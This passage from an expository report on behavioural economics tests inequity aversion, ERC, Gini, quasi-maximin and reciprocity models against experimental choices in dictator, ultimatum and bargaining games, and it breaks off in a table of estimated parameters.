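Inequity aversion predicted choices poorly in the envy game. The option it predicts gives both of the other people less than either alternative does, and only one of 30 students chose it. In two further versions, Engelmann and Strobel paid person 2 extra for choosing this option, up to 2 marks more than for option A. It was then the best choice for both selfish and inequity-averse people, but only 10 of 60 students chose it.

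The five games also provide a test of the Gini coefficient, which Engelmann and Strobel did not consider. Since person 2's payoff is constant within each game, both Gini utilities favour the option with the lowest *G*:

| Motive | Tax 1 | Tax 2 | Envy | Rich | Poor | Average share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | C | A | B | A | C | 27% |
| Inequity aversion | A | C | C | A | C | 39% |
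| Lowest *G* | A | C | A | C | C | 57% |
| Efficiency | A | A | A | A | A | 57% |
| Maximin | A | C | A | C | any | 63% (four games) |

Someone choosing at random would match a single prediction a third of the time, so ERC did slightly worse than chance. (This is a little harsh on all three equality models, because selfish people have no reason to prefer any of the options.)

Part of the Gini coefficient's success comes from differences in the total payoff. In the envy game, the gap between richest and poorest is larger in option A (11 marks) than in option C (9 marks), but *G* is lower (0.25 against 0.32) because the total is 29 marks rather than 19. In the rich game the three coefficients are 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, and these differences are surely too small to have decided anyone's choice. The poor game is a better test because *G* is 0.29 in option A and only 0.14 in option C, and there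 60 percent chose option A, the less equal of the two.

Maximin can't influence choices in the poor game, because the chooser is the poorest person and gets 4 marks in every option. Most choosers gave the largest total to people who were already ahead of them. The third of choosers who picked option C behaved as an inequity-averse or ERC player would. Engelmann and Strobel note that this is compatible with Fehr and Schmidt's claim that only some people dislike inequity, if the rest are guided by efficiency.

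### Maximin and efficiency combined

Charness and Rabin built these two motives into a utility function, often called the quasi-maximin model:

*U*ᵢ = (1 − *w*)*x*ᵢ + *w*[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × *c*].

The weight *w* is how much a player cares about the group rather than their own money, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the group's total. In Tax 2, option C gives the poorest person 2 marks more than option A and the group 6 marks less, so the player chooses C if 2δ is greater than 6(1 − δ), which means δ is above 3/4. In the rich game the threshold is 2/3. In the model, people with different values of δ can therefore choose differently between A and C in these games. Option B in Tax 2 is exactly halfway between A and C for both the poorest person's payoff and the total, so it is never the only best choice, although 17% picked it.

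Charness and Rabin's own experiments in Barcelona and Berkeley covered 29 games, including a three-player game that directly tested ERC. The chooser could take $5.75 while the others also got $5.75 each, or take $6 while the others got $9 and $3. The chooser gets exactly a third of the total either way, so every ERC player who cares about money should take the $6. Of 24 people, 54% gave up the extra 25 cents. An inequity-averse player does so if α + β is above 1/6, and a quasi-maximin player does so if they care enough about the poorest person. ERC can't explain even this small sacrifice, because ERC players are indifferent to how the rest of the money is divided among the others.

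In two other games, a third person divided money between two people without knowing their own payoff, which should have discouraged them from comparing it with the others'. Given a choice between 400 pesetas each and a split of 750 and 375, 54% chose the unequal split. When the unequal split was 1,200 and 0, only 18% chose it, although the total was larger. A quasi-maximin player chooses the first unequal split and rejects the second if δ is between 0.5 and 0.93.

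The model also did well in seven two-player games where only one person made a decision. It was compatible with 97% of these choices, against 75% for models in which people dislike differences in payoffs. This measure favors flexible models because they are compatible with more choices, so Charness and Rabin also looked only at choices for which a model made a single prediction. Their model correctly predicted 54 out of 62 such choices, and the models based on disliking differences correctly predicted 49 out of 106.

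The quasi-maximin model cannot explain why players reject positive ultimatum offers, because a rejection lowers the total payoff and cannot raise the lowest one. Charness and Rabin concede this and attribute rejections to a separate reaction to unfair treatment, which they add to a fuller version of the model.

### Objections to the three-person choices

Bolton and Ockenfels replied to Engelmann and Strobel in 2006 with games in which three people voted by majority on how to divide money. They took the votes to show that people will pay more for equality than for efficiency. Engelmann and Strobel thought the comparison was lopsided, because voters could gain far more equality than efficiency. Perfect equality was also always available, whereas in Engelmann and Strobel's own games people could reduce inequality but not eliminate it. Both sets of results could be right if many people value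 an exactly equal split for its own sake, as ultimatum experiments by Güth, Huck and Müller suggest.

Another objection was that the Berlin participants were economics students. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated two of the games and found that economics students chose the largest total even more often than in Berlin, while other students chose the most equal option significantly more often. Teaching may partly explain this, although the Berlin students were only a few weeks into their first course. Engelmann and Strobel answer that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants were not economics students and still supported the quasi-maximin model.

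Subjects may also have cared more about the total payoff because they did not know their roles. When Engelmann and Strobel assigned roles in advance in two of the games, the share of subjects choosing the efficient option fell from 60% to 50% in one and from 40% to 33% in the other. Neither change was statistically significant.

People also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Kamas and Preston gave each participant ten similar three-player games. About two thirds chose consistently in all ten, 27% in line with inequality aversion, 25% with quasi-maximin and 14% with selfishness. Women were much more likely than men to be inequality-averse (38% against 10%) and less likely to fit quasi-maximin (17% against 38%). A researcher who recruited mostly male economics students could easily conclude that inequality aversion is very rare.

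### Two direct tests of the quasi-maximin model

Cox and Sadiraj tested maximin and efficiency separately. In their second and third experiments, a dictator chose among three ways of paying three other people. The dictator got 15 dollars whichever they chose, and all payoffs include a show-up fee of 5 dollars.

| | Payoffs of the others | Total with dictator | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, row 1 | 5, 11, 11 | 42 | 15% |
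| Experiment 2, row 2 | 5, 20, 20 | 60 | 70% |
| Experiment 2, row 3 | 5, 7, 38 | 65 | 15% |
| Experiment 3, row 1 | 5, 20, 20 | 60 | 6% |
| Experiment 3, row 2 | 8, 17, 20 | 60 | 88% |
| Experiment 3, row 3 | 9, 10, 26 | 60 | 6% |

The lowest payoff is constant in experiment 2, so a quasi-maximin player should choose row 3, which has the largest total. Five of the 33 dictators chose it. In experiment 3 the total is constant, so such a player should choose row 3 because it has the highest minimum. Two of the 32 dictators chose it. Neither prediction depends on the size of *w* or δ, if the dictator cares about the group at all.

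People understandably avoided these rows. In experiment 3, moving from row 2 to row 3 gives the poorest person $1 more and costs the second poorest $7. This is an improvement under a function that depends only on the lowest payoff. Engelmann and Strobel report that Bolton and Ockenfels got similar results in a six-person dictator game, and they accept that considering only the minimum is too crude.

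The two experiments also provide evidence about the equality models, though Cox and Sadiraj did not design them for that. In experiment 2, ERC predicts only row 2, which gives the dictator exactly a quarter of the total, and 70% chose it. Inequity aversion predicts row 1, where nobody gets more than the dictator, but few dictators chose it. In experiment 3, the dictator's share is a quarter in every row, so ERC makes no prediction. Inequity aversion predicts row 2, which 88% chose.

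The Gini coefficient also predicts row 2 in experiment 3. In experiment 2 its prediction depends on whether players count the 5-dollar turn-up fee. With the fee, the coefficient is 0.18 in row 1 and 0.21 in row 2, so a Gini player prefers row 1. Without it, the figures are 0.34 and 0.31, and the player prefers row 2. An experimenter would have to know how people treat the fee to make a definite prediction.

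In Cox and Sadiraj's altruistic utility function, every extra dollar for anyone is good, but a dollar is worth less to people who already have more:

*U*ᵢ = (1/ρ)(*x*ᵢ^ρ + θ × sum of *x*ⱼ^ρ over the other players), where ρ < 1 and 0 ≤ θ < 1.

The weight θ is how much the others matter compared with oneself, and a lower ρ makes the value of an additional dollar fall faster as payoffs rise. In experiment 2, this player always prefers row 2 to row 1, and prefers row 2 to row 3 if ρ is below about 0.59. In experiment 3, the player chooses row 2 if θ is positive and ρ is above about −3.7. With ρ between these two values, the model is compatible with 85% of the choices in experiment 2 and 88% in experiment 3. It doesn't have to assume a dislike of inequality, because moving money from a rich person to a poor one increases the sum. But like the quasi-maximin model, it can't explain why anybody would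 reject a positive ultimatum offer.

### Larger groups

In the inequity aversion model, a dictator's preference for equality must be stronger in larger groups to explain equal sharing. With *n* players, the dictator shares when β is above (*n* − 1)/*n*, a threshold that rises from 1/2 with one recipient to about 0.96 with 23.

Stahl and Haruvy ran dictator games with up to 23 recipients. Engelmann and Strobel report that the median dictator stayed close to an equal division even in large groups, which would require an almost universal and extreme dislike of being ahead. The method probably encouraged generosity, since a draw picked one dictator from the whole group and one game out of 15, so any given choice was unlikely to count. When Stahl and Haruvy chose the dictator in advance and used a single game with five recipients, 83% of dictators kept at least three quarters of the pie.

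Rutström and Williams found almost no sharing in groups of 12 who had earned the money. The participants' performance placed them in four income classes, which received 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total. Someone in the second class could have made everyone's earnings equal by giving up a sixth of their own. All but one participant chose the division that paid them the most.

### How inequity aversion can increase inequality

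In the games discussed so far, a dislike of inequality makes results more equal or has no effect. Montero (2006) proves in *Inequity Aversion May Increase Inequity* that it can make results less equal when a group decides by majority.

The game is Baron and Ferejohn's model, a standard one for bargaining in parliaments. A random draw picks one player to propose a division of the budget. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, new draws pick a proposer, possibly the same one, until a proposal passes. Montero assumes that all players have the same α and β, that they know this, and that their strategies don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

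In a three-player game with a budget of 12 dollars and no cost of delay, the proposer needs one other vote. If β is below 2/3, the proposer doesn't want to share with anyone whose vote they don't need, so they offer *y* to one partner, keep 12 − *y*, and give the third player nothing. The proposer lowers *y* until the partner is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

Accepting gives the partner

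*A* = *y* − (α/2)(12 − 2*y*) − (β/2)*y*.

After a rejection, the partner has an equal chance of three positions in the next round:

- proposer, with utility *P* = 12 − *y* − (β/2)(24 − 3*y*)
- somebody else's partner, with utility *A* again
- left out, with utility −6α, because the other two have 12 dollars between them.

Indifference therefore requires *A* = (*P* + *A* − 6α)/3. Solving for the offer gives

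*y* = 12(2 + α − 2β)/(6 + 4α − 5β).

Selfish players, with α = β = 0, offer 4 dollars and keep 8. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the offer falls to 3.20 dollars and the proposer keeps 8.80, which raises *G* from 0.44 to 0.49. Increasing either parameter always lowers the offer, but if β is 0, the offer never drops below 3 dollars, however large α becomes.

The partner's utility from accepting 3.20 dollars is −0.40, so this person would rather everybody had nothing. Rejecting the offer would achieve that in an ultimatum game, but here it only starts another round, in which they may be left out. Someone who hates being behind fears that outcome most. If the first rejection ended the game, the same person would demand at least 3.43 dollars, while a selfish one would accept almost any positive amount. Inequity aversion thus strengthens a responder's bargaining position when a rejection ends the game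 and weakens it when bargaining continues.

Montero compares this to risk aversion. A player who rejects an offer gambles on ending up in either the best or the worst position in the group, and players who dislike inequality dislike both positions more than selfish players do. The same reasoning applies to ERC players who dislike unequal shares but would still prefer to keep the whole budget. With five players and a majority of three, selfish proposers give two partners 20% each. When players are inequity averse with α = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the partners get about 15% each.

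Impatience normally helps the proposer, because impatient partners accept less to avoid waiting. But it has the opposite effect when a partner would rather everybody had nothing than accept the proposal. Such a partner benefits from delay, since nobody has any money in the meantime, so the proposer has to offer more as the partner's impatience increases.

Neither effect had appeared in experiments when Montero wrote. Participants in Baron and Ferejohn's game rejected very small offers, their divisions were more equal than the selfish prediction, and costly delay helped proposers in the usual way. In this game, the inequity aversion model implies a less equal division than selfishness does, so it doesn't explain why the divisions were more equal. Montero suggests that participants may have followed rules of thumb, or rejected low offers to punish the proposer.

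### Two people bargaining over a third

Schwaninger also studied a powerless third person, but in a much less structured setting than the ultimatum game. Two bargainers had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and a third person who had no say. The bargainers could make as many offers as they liked but couldn't talk, and all three people got nothing if the two didn't agree. The experiment had 144 participants, and the bargainers met a new partner in each of the 15 rounds that Schwaninger analysed.

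The third person received something in 65% of agreements, most often an equal share of 24 points. The two bargainers gave themselves equal amounts in over 90% of all agreements, and in 94% of those in which the third person got something. In 720 opening offers, no bargainer proposed to give up more for the third person than the other bargainer would.

Pairwise comparison explains this. Suppose both bargainers have 36 points and one of them gives up a point for the third person. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this narrows the giver's lead over the third person by 2 but puts the giver 1 behind the other bargainer. Utility changes by

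−1 + β − α/2,

which is always negative because β is below 1. If each gives up half a point instead, nobody falls behind a bargaining partner, and the change is −0.5 + 0.75β, which is positive if β is above 2/3. An inequity-averse bargainer will help the third person, but only if the other one pays too. An ERC bargainer has no such scruple about falling behind.

To predict the agreements, Schwaninger assumed that the two bargainers maximise the product of their utilities, a standard solution due to John Nash. If the bargainers are inequity averse, the third person usually gets either nothing or an equal share. For example, bargainers with β of 0.45 and 0.7 leave the third person with nothing. If the second bargainer has a β of 0.9 instead, all three get equal amounts, even though the first would give nothing as a dictator. This fits the behaviour of the many people who gave the third person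 nothing with one partner and a third with another.

Schwaninger then estimated one parameter per person and measured how much of the variation in the third person's payoff each model explained. The pairwise model explained 79%, a model with ERC's comparison to the average and its increasing penalty explained 69%, and a linear version of the comparison to the average explained 10%. In simulations with random data, the ERC-type model was the most flexible of the three, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain why it fit worse than the pairwise model.

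This reverses the conclusion from the Güth and van Damme game, probably because an ultimatum responder gets one take-it-or-leave-it offer, while Schwaninger's bargainers could keep answering unequal proposals with equal ones. People may always have disliked falling behind a bargaining partner but had no good way to act on it.

### Equal splits without a taste for equality

An equal division between bargainers does not necessarily come from a preference for equality. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three divide money by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds. If every proposal failed, the players got fixed default payoffs.

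The Gini coefficient is useful here for describing results. It is 0 if all three players get the same amount, 1/3 if two split everything equally and leave out the third, and 2/3 if the proposer takes everything. It doesn't appear in anyone's utility function, and a low value doesn't explain why the players chose that division.

With self-interested players, longer games should not produce more equal outcomes. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol propose in that order, and all three know the order. Carol would be in a strong position in the last round, so Bob would offer her nothing in the second. She therefore expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails, and in equilibrium she lets Alice keep everything. But this reasoning takes several steps, and both Alice and Carol may get it wrong.

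In one-round games, students at the California Institute of Technology mostly bought the cheaper of the two votes. Those who did kept 77% of the money on average (a *G* of about 0.51), and only 9% of such proposals split it equally. In three-round games, proposers who made an offer to the weaker partner kept just over half on average (a *G* of about 1/3), and 62% of these proposals were equal splits. At the University of California, Irvine, equal splits with the weaker partner rose from 12% in one-round games to as much as 90% in three-round games. Fairness had a visible effect on how people voted in three-round games but not in one-round games.

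A fixed dislike of inequality should have affected the votes in the short games too. Agranov and colleagues think that people turn to equal splits when they can't tell who is in a weak position. Uncertainty about a partner can also give a selfish proposer a reason to be fair. If the proposer thinks that the partner's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum of at least one half, the chance that the partner accepts a share *s* is proportional to *s* up to that maximum. The proposer keeps 1 − *s* if the partner accepts. If they expect nothing after a rejection, they should maximise *s*(1 − *s*), so the best offer is one half.

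## Intentions, procedures and chance

All of these utility functions are outcome-based, so a responder's answer to an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 should not depend on what else the proposer could have done. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, tested this prediction with four small ultimatum games. In each game the proposer had two options. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the other varied:

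| Proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

The equality models have to predict the same rejection rate for 8/2 in all four games. Each model has a condition for rejecting 8/2, such as an α above 1/3 under inequity aversion, and a responder who meets it in one game meets it in all of them. Changing the shape of the penalty or adding a concern for efficiency or the worst-off player wouldn't change this, since utility would still depend only on payoffs. Allowing for random mistakes wouldn't change it either, because the utilities of accepting and rejecting 8/2 differ by the same amount in every game.

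Someone measuring inequity aversion would conclude that 44% of people have an α above 1/3 if they used the first game, and 9% if they used the last.

In the third game, the proposer had no choice, so the offer revealed no intention, but 18% of responders still chose to get nothing rather than accept 2 while the proposer got 8. If the same people also rejected the offer in the 5/5 game, dislike of the outcome explains about two fifths of the rejections there. In the last game, 9% rejected the offer even though the proposer had picked the more generous option.

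### How unkind an 8/2 split seems

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person was dividing 10 Swiss francs with them. The students rated the kindness of possible divisions under different sets of options, from −100 to +100. An 8/2 split received an average rating of −71 when the other person could also have chosen 5/5 or 2/8, and −48 when the only alternative was 2/8. The average was −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the student.

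These ratings put the four situations in the same order as the rejection rates, although they come from different people and the first set of options differs slightly. A proposer who chooses 8/2 over 2/8 could have been much more generous only by taking the smaller share, and most people apparently don't expect that of a stranger.

### Offers from a random device

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, removed the proposer's intention by letting a random device choose the offer. According to Falk and Fischbacher, responders accepted a given offer much more often from the device than from a person, but some still rejected extremely unequal offers. *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* reports a similar pattern for offers that gave the responder less desirable coins. Fewer people rejected such an offer when it came from a computer rather than a human, but some still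 did.

Randomness also seems to weaken people's responses to generous treatment. Falk and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Charness in which workers learned their wage and then chose how much costly effort to put in. Higher wages led to more effort, but less so when a third party or a random draw had set the wage. Falk and Fischbacher also cite two studies that did not find that intentions matter this much.

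### A utility function with kindness in it

Falk and Fischbacher's model of reciprocity keeps the payoff gap but lets its importance depend on whether the other player could have acted differently. For a player *i* who makes one decision in response to player *j*, the utility function is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ρᵢ × kindness × reciprocation, where

- kindness = ϑ × (the payoff *j* seems to intend for *i*, minus the payoff *j* seems to intend for themselves)
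- reciprocation = the change in *j*'s expected payoff that *i*'s response brings about.

The weight ρ measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. An 8/2 offer has negative kindness, and rejecting it has a negative effect on the proposer's payoff, so the product of the two is positive and rejection adds to the responder's utility.

The intention factor ϑ is 1 if the proposer could reasonably have made a better offer, and ε otherwise. In the model's fuller version, ϑ can also lie between ε and 1 if the better offer would have left the proposer somewhat behind. The value of ε is between 0 and 1 and differs between people. People with ε = 1 care only about the outcome, as in the equality models, while people with ε = 0 never punish a proposer who could not reasonably have made a better offer. In the 5/5 game ϑ is 1, but in the 2/8 game it falls to ε because the better offer would have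 left the proposer as far behind as the responder is now.

If the pie is 1 and the offer is a share *s* below one half, the responder accepts with probability

*p* = *s* / [ϑρ(1 − 2*s*)(1 − *s*)],

or with certainty if this is above 1. The model gives a probability because kindness depends on what the responder thinks the proposer expects. A proposer who expects a rejection isn't really planning to walk away with 8, so the offer is less unkind and the responder has less reason to reject it. In equilibrium, the responder rejects just often enough to be indifferent.

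Falk and Fischbacher give the example of a responder with ρ = 2 and ε = 0.2. This responder accepts an offer of 20% of the pie 21% of the time if it comes from a person, and always if it comes from a random device. For an offer of 10%, the probabilities are 7% from a person and 35% from a random device. The model therefore matches both of Blount's findings.

The model does less well on the other three small games. It predicts the same rejection rate in all three, because ϑ equals ε in each, but the actual rates were 27%, 18% and 9%. A theory about people's characters might do better. Fehr and Schmidt distinguish reciprocity based on intentions from "type-based" reciprocity, in which people are kind to good people and hostile to bad ones. Choosing 8/2 over 5/5 suggests that a proposer is selfish, while choosing it over 10/0 suggests that they are not entirely selfish. Choosing 8/2 over 2/8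 reveals little about the proposer's character, and an 8/2 offer reveals nothing about it if the proposer had no alternative.

The size of the pie causes another problem. Kindness and reciprocation are both amounts of money, so their product grows a hundredfold when the pie grows tenfold. With ρ = 2, the smallest offer a responder is certain to accept rises from 36% of a pie of 1 to 48% of a pie of 10. In the experiments in Slovakia and India, however, responders became more accepting as the stakes rose.

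In the dictator game, the recipient has done nothing intentional, so ϑ is ε and the dictator gives a share of

1/2 × [1 − 1/(ερ)],

or nothing if ερ is at most 1. All of this giving comes from the part of the model that concerns outcomes. A dictator never gives more than half, and never gives to someone who is already equally well off, so the gifts in Cox and Sadiraj's first experiment remain unexplained. It is also hard to fit both games with one set of parameters. With ε = 0.2, a dictator needs a ρ of 10 to give a quarter of the pie, and as a responder would then reject an offer of 40% two times out of three.

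### Spite or a moral rule

People who reject low offers may instead be following a moral rule. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, examine this with a model that combines Fehr and Schmidt's α and β with "universalisation", which means asking what would happen if everyone acted as I do. A player puts a weight of 1 − κ on their own payoff and κ on the payoff they would get if the other player used the same strategy. A strategy consists of an offer and a rejection threshold, which players choose before they know which role they will have. Someone who offers 3 but rejects anything below 4 would earn nothing against a copy of themselves.

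Universalisation alone never leads anyone to reject a positive offer, unless κ is 1 and the player doesn't care about their actual payoff at all. If utility is linear in money and a player's own offer is at least as high as their threshold, the threshold is

α/(1 − κ + 2α).

This is zero when α is zero. With α = 1/3, it is 20% when κ = 0 and about 24% when κ = 0.25. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that rejections come from spite, their name for α, and that morality amplifies it.

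The amplification follows from how they set up the function. The weight on morality reduces the weight on the player's own money but not the dislike of being behind, so envy matters more by comparison. The model also leaves out reciprocity, as they acknowledge. The result that rejection requires spite therefore rules out a purely moral explanation of this kind, but not anger at the proposer.

Universalisation could explain part of the difference between Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's games, though. Take a player with κ = 0.2 who would offer 5/5 if possible. In the 5/5 game, rejecting 8/2 is morally harmless because a copy of this player would never offer it. The player rejects it if α is above 0.27. If 8/2 is the only possible offer, a copy would have to make it too, and rejecting it would leave both with nothing. The player then rejects it only if α is above 0.6.

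To see who the rejecters might be, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe reanalysed an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger at Tilburg University. The participants, mostly students, had played small ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in both roles. For the 96 people in the new analysis, a model with three types gave these estimates:

| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted dictator gift | Predicted ultimatum behaviour |
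|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% of the pie | Rejects very low offers |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | Accepts everything |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | Nothing | Rejects very low offers |

The first type dislikes inequality in both directions. The third dislikes being behind but enjoys being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions exclude. An observer who saw only the rejections might conclude that both types value equality.

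The predicted thresholds average about 3% of the pie across individuals, far below the 33% in a 2014 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore treat the predictions as qualitative. The predictions do reproduce one pattern from the 2014 experiment, that people who gave either nothing or half as dictators were the most likely to set high thresholds.

### One prize and a coin

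Suppose Ann and Ben both want an indivisible prize worth 10 dollars. Someone can give it to Ann, give it to Ben or toss a coin. In every case one of them ends up with 10 dollars and the other with nothing, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5. Many people would still say that tossing the coin is fairer than simply giving the prize to Ann.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, can't represent this preference if utility depends only on final payoffs. It values a gamble at the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The coin toss is therefore worth

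1/2 × *U*(10, 0) + 1/2 × *U*(0, 10).

The expected utility of a fair coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. If the person deciding is indifferent between giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Ben, the coin toss must be as good as either. This holds for any function *U*, so a better measure of inequality wouldn't make the coin toss preferable. Peter Diamond made this argument in 1967, long before economists wrote down the models in this report.

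The problem also affects people who have a stake in the result. Suppose a proposer offers to toss a coin for the whole pie of 10, and rejection leaves both players with nothing:

| Responder | Wins | Loses | Coin toss | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 5 | −10 | −2.50 | 5 |
| ERC, *a* = 1, *b* = 50 | 3.75 | −6.25 | −1.25 | 5 |
| Multiplied Gini, *λ* = 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.50 | 5 |

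The first two responders would reject the coin toss, because it is worth less to them than rejection, which is worth 0. An inequity-averse responder values the coin toss at 5(1 − α − β), so anyone whose α and β add up to more than 1 would rather both players get nothing than each have an even chance of getting everything.

In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied a game in which two players both gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. One player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. In some versions the proposer could offer an even division, and in others an unbiased lottery. Bolton and colleagues found similar patterns of acceptance and rejection in both cases, and concluded that an unbiased lottery is an acceptable substitute for an unbiased division.

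### Mixing expected and final payoffs

The obvious repair is to let people care about expected payoffs as well as final ones. Before the coin lands, Ann and Ben each expect 5 dollars, so their prospects are equal. Write θ for the weight on this kind of equality. The value of a gamble is then

*V* = θ × *U*(expected payoffs) + (1 − θ) × (expected value of *U*(final payoffs)).

The inequity-averse responder in the table values the coin toss at 5θ − 2.5(1 − θ). This is better than rejection if θ is above 1/3, and as good as an equal split only if θ is 1. Saito's extension of inequity aversion to uncertain payoffs has this form.

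Comparing two lotteries shows whether final payoffs matter too. *Social Preferences under Risk* (Gaudeul, 2015) describes both. In the first, a coin toss gives two people either 1 dollar each or nothing. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets 1 dollar, and the other gets nothing. Each person has an even chance of a dollar in both lotteries, so someone with θ = 1 is indifferent between them. The inequity-averse responder with θ = 0 values the first at 0.50 and the second at −0.25.

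In Gaudeul's experiment, a significant minority disliked lotteries with unequal results, even when the screen showed the total payoff instead of the other person's, which made the two payoffs harder to compare. The second lottery also guarantees the pair a dollar between them, an advantage that may hide some of this dislike. Of the earlier experiments Gaudeul reviews, two support a mixture of both concerns, while two others found no aversion to unequal results as such. The size of θ therefore remains quite uncertain.

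Any positive θ can conflict with expected utility theory, because a person may prefer a gamble to each of its possible outcomes. Ismail and Peeters (2023) show in *Social preferences and expected utility* what avoiding this conflict would require. In their example, Alice chooses between two actions that give her expected payoffs of 5 and 15, while Bob expects 10 either way. Alice loses 1 unit of utility whenever her expected payoff differs from Bob's, so the actions are worth 4 and 14 to her. Randomising equally between them gives her an expected payoff of 10, the same as Bob's, and removes the penalty.

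If Alice obeys expected utility theory in this game, randomising must be worth 9 to her, the average of 4 and 14. Since there is no inequality penalty left to subtract, she must also value the gamble at 9 when Bob isn't involved, even though her selfish utilities average 10. Her private dislike of randomising must exactly cancel her social preference for it. This makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose to randomise, because Alice never prefers randomising to both actions.

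### After the coin has landed

Suppose the coin has landed and Ann has won. Handing her the prize gives her 10 for certain and Ben nothing, while a second toss would make their expected payoffs equal again. Someone who cares enough about equal expected payoffs should therefore want to toss again after every result. Mark Machina's answer is that Ben has already had his chance. This seems right, but it means that the value of giving Ann the prize depends on what happened earlier as well as on the payoffs and the remaining chances.

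Bolton and colleagues found evidence of such a dependence in a second game, where a random draw chose the offer. Responders accepted an unequal offer more readily when it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. The payoffs were the same and neither draw involved intentions, so outcome-based and reciprocity models cannot explain the difference.

This also makes Blount's experiment harder to interpret. Replacing a person with a random device removes the intention behind a low offer, but it may also introduce a procedure that responders consider fair, which could explain some of the additional acceptances. The small game in which the proposer had no alternative to 8/2 avoids this problem because it involved no random draw.

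Bolton and colleagues extended ERC after the fact to cover their results, but they think a proper explanation requires more research on competing norms of fairness. A responder who gets 2 dollars from a fair draw has been treated equally under one norm and unequally under another, and a measure of inequality can't determine which norm the responder will apply.

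## Estimating the parameters and predicting from one game to another

Most of the worked examples so far have used invented players, such as one with α = 1 and β = 0.5. To predict how real people will play a new game, a researcher must first estimate their parameters from a game they have already played. Such predictions are also a demanding test of whether α and β describe something stable about a person. If they do, the values from one game should predict that person's choices in another.

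### Reading α and β from choices

A responder's rejection threshold can be used to estimate α. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) asked people at Royal Holloway, University of London, whether they would accept each whole-pound offer from a pie of £20. Someone who rejects £5 and accepts £6 is presumably indifferent somewhere in between, say at £5.50. Accepting £5.50 would leave this person £9 behind the proposer, so 5.50 − 9α = 0, and α is about 0.61.

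The method is imprecise at both extremes. Someone who accepts every offer, including nothing, could have an α of 0 or a negative one. Someone who insists on half the pie has an α of at least 4.5, possibly far higher.

In the linear model, an ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 1/2, and ultimatum offers depend partly on what the proposer expects the responder to do. Blanco and colleagues therefore used a modified dictator game with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or choose an equal split, which rose from £0 to £20 each. A dictator who first prefers the equal split at £13 each would be indifferent at about £12.50. Keeping the £20 has a utility of 20 − 20β, so 20 − 20β ≈ 12.5 and β is about 0.375.

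These calculations assume that people care only about their own money and about inequality. Suppose a player also values every pound of the total payoff at *e*. In any two-player game, this player behaves exactly like an inequity-averse player with

- α′ = (α − *e*)/(1 + 2*e*)
- β′ = (β + *e*)/(1 + 2*e*).

A player with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and *e* = 0.3 would appear to have an α of about 0.13 and a β of about 0.31. This is not a problem when predicting other two-player games, as Blanco and colleagues point out, but it means a high estimate of β is not necessarily evidence of a strong dislike of inequality.

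### Why ERC is harder to estimate

Inequity aversion has a fixed formula with two unknown numbers per person. ERC does not specify the shape of the motivation function, so a rejection threshold shows only that two particular outcomes are equally good to that person. The threshold is little help in predicting what the same person would do with a pie of a different size. A researcher who wants to estimate ERC has to choose a shape first.

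The example function from earlier sections shows how much this choice matters. With *a* = 1 and a pie of £20, a responder with a threshold of one quarter must have *b* = 160. The penalty for having the whole pie is then £20, so as a dictator this person would be indifferent between keeping all £20 and leaving both players with nothing. Of the 61 people whose parameters Blanco and colleagues could estimate, only 2 preferred leaving both players with nothing to keeping the £20.

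An obvious solution is to use separate values of *b* for being behind and being ahead. If everyone's function has the same shape and people differ only in these two weights, their order in each of the two games is the same under ERC as under inequity aversion. Blanco and colleagues conclude that their results apply equally to this restricted version of ERC. A defender of the general model could still reject this restriction, but would then have to propose a different one before the model could predict anything about individuals.

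### The average person in 40 articles

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates of α or β from 40 articles. They gave more weight to the more precise estimates and found a mean α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and a mean β of 0.331 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), used 85 estimates and found a similar mean α of 0.426.

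Someone with these two means would reject ultimatum offers below 24% of the pie, which is realistic, but would give nothing as a dictator.

The model can therefore explain giving only through differences between people. In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people had a β of 0, 30% had 0.25 and 40% had 0.6. The average is 0.315, slightly below Nunnari and Pozzi's. But the last group would split the pie equally, so the average gift would be 20%. A mean β is of little use for predicting dictator games unless we also know how β varies.

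The estimates also depend on the type of task:

| Task | Mean α | Mean β |
|---|---|---|
| Games where others' actions matter | 0.63 | 0.11 |
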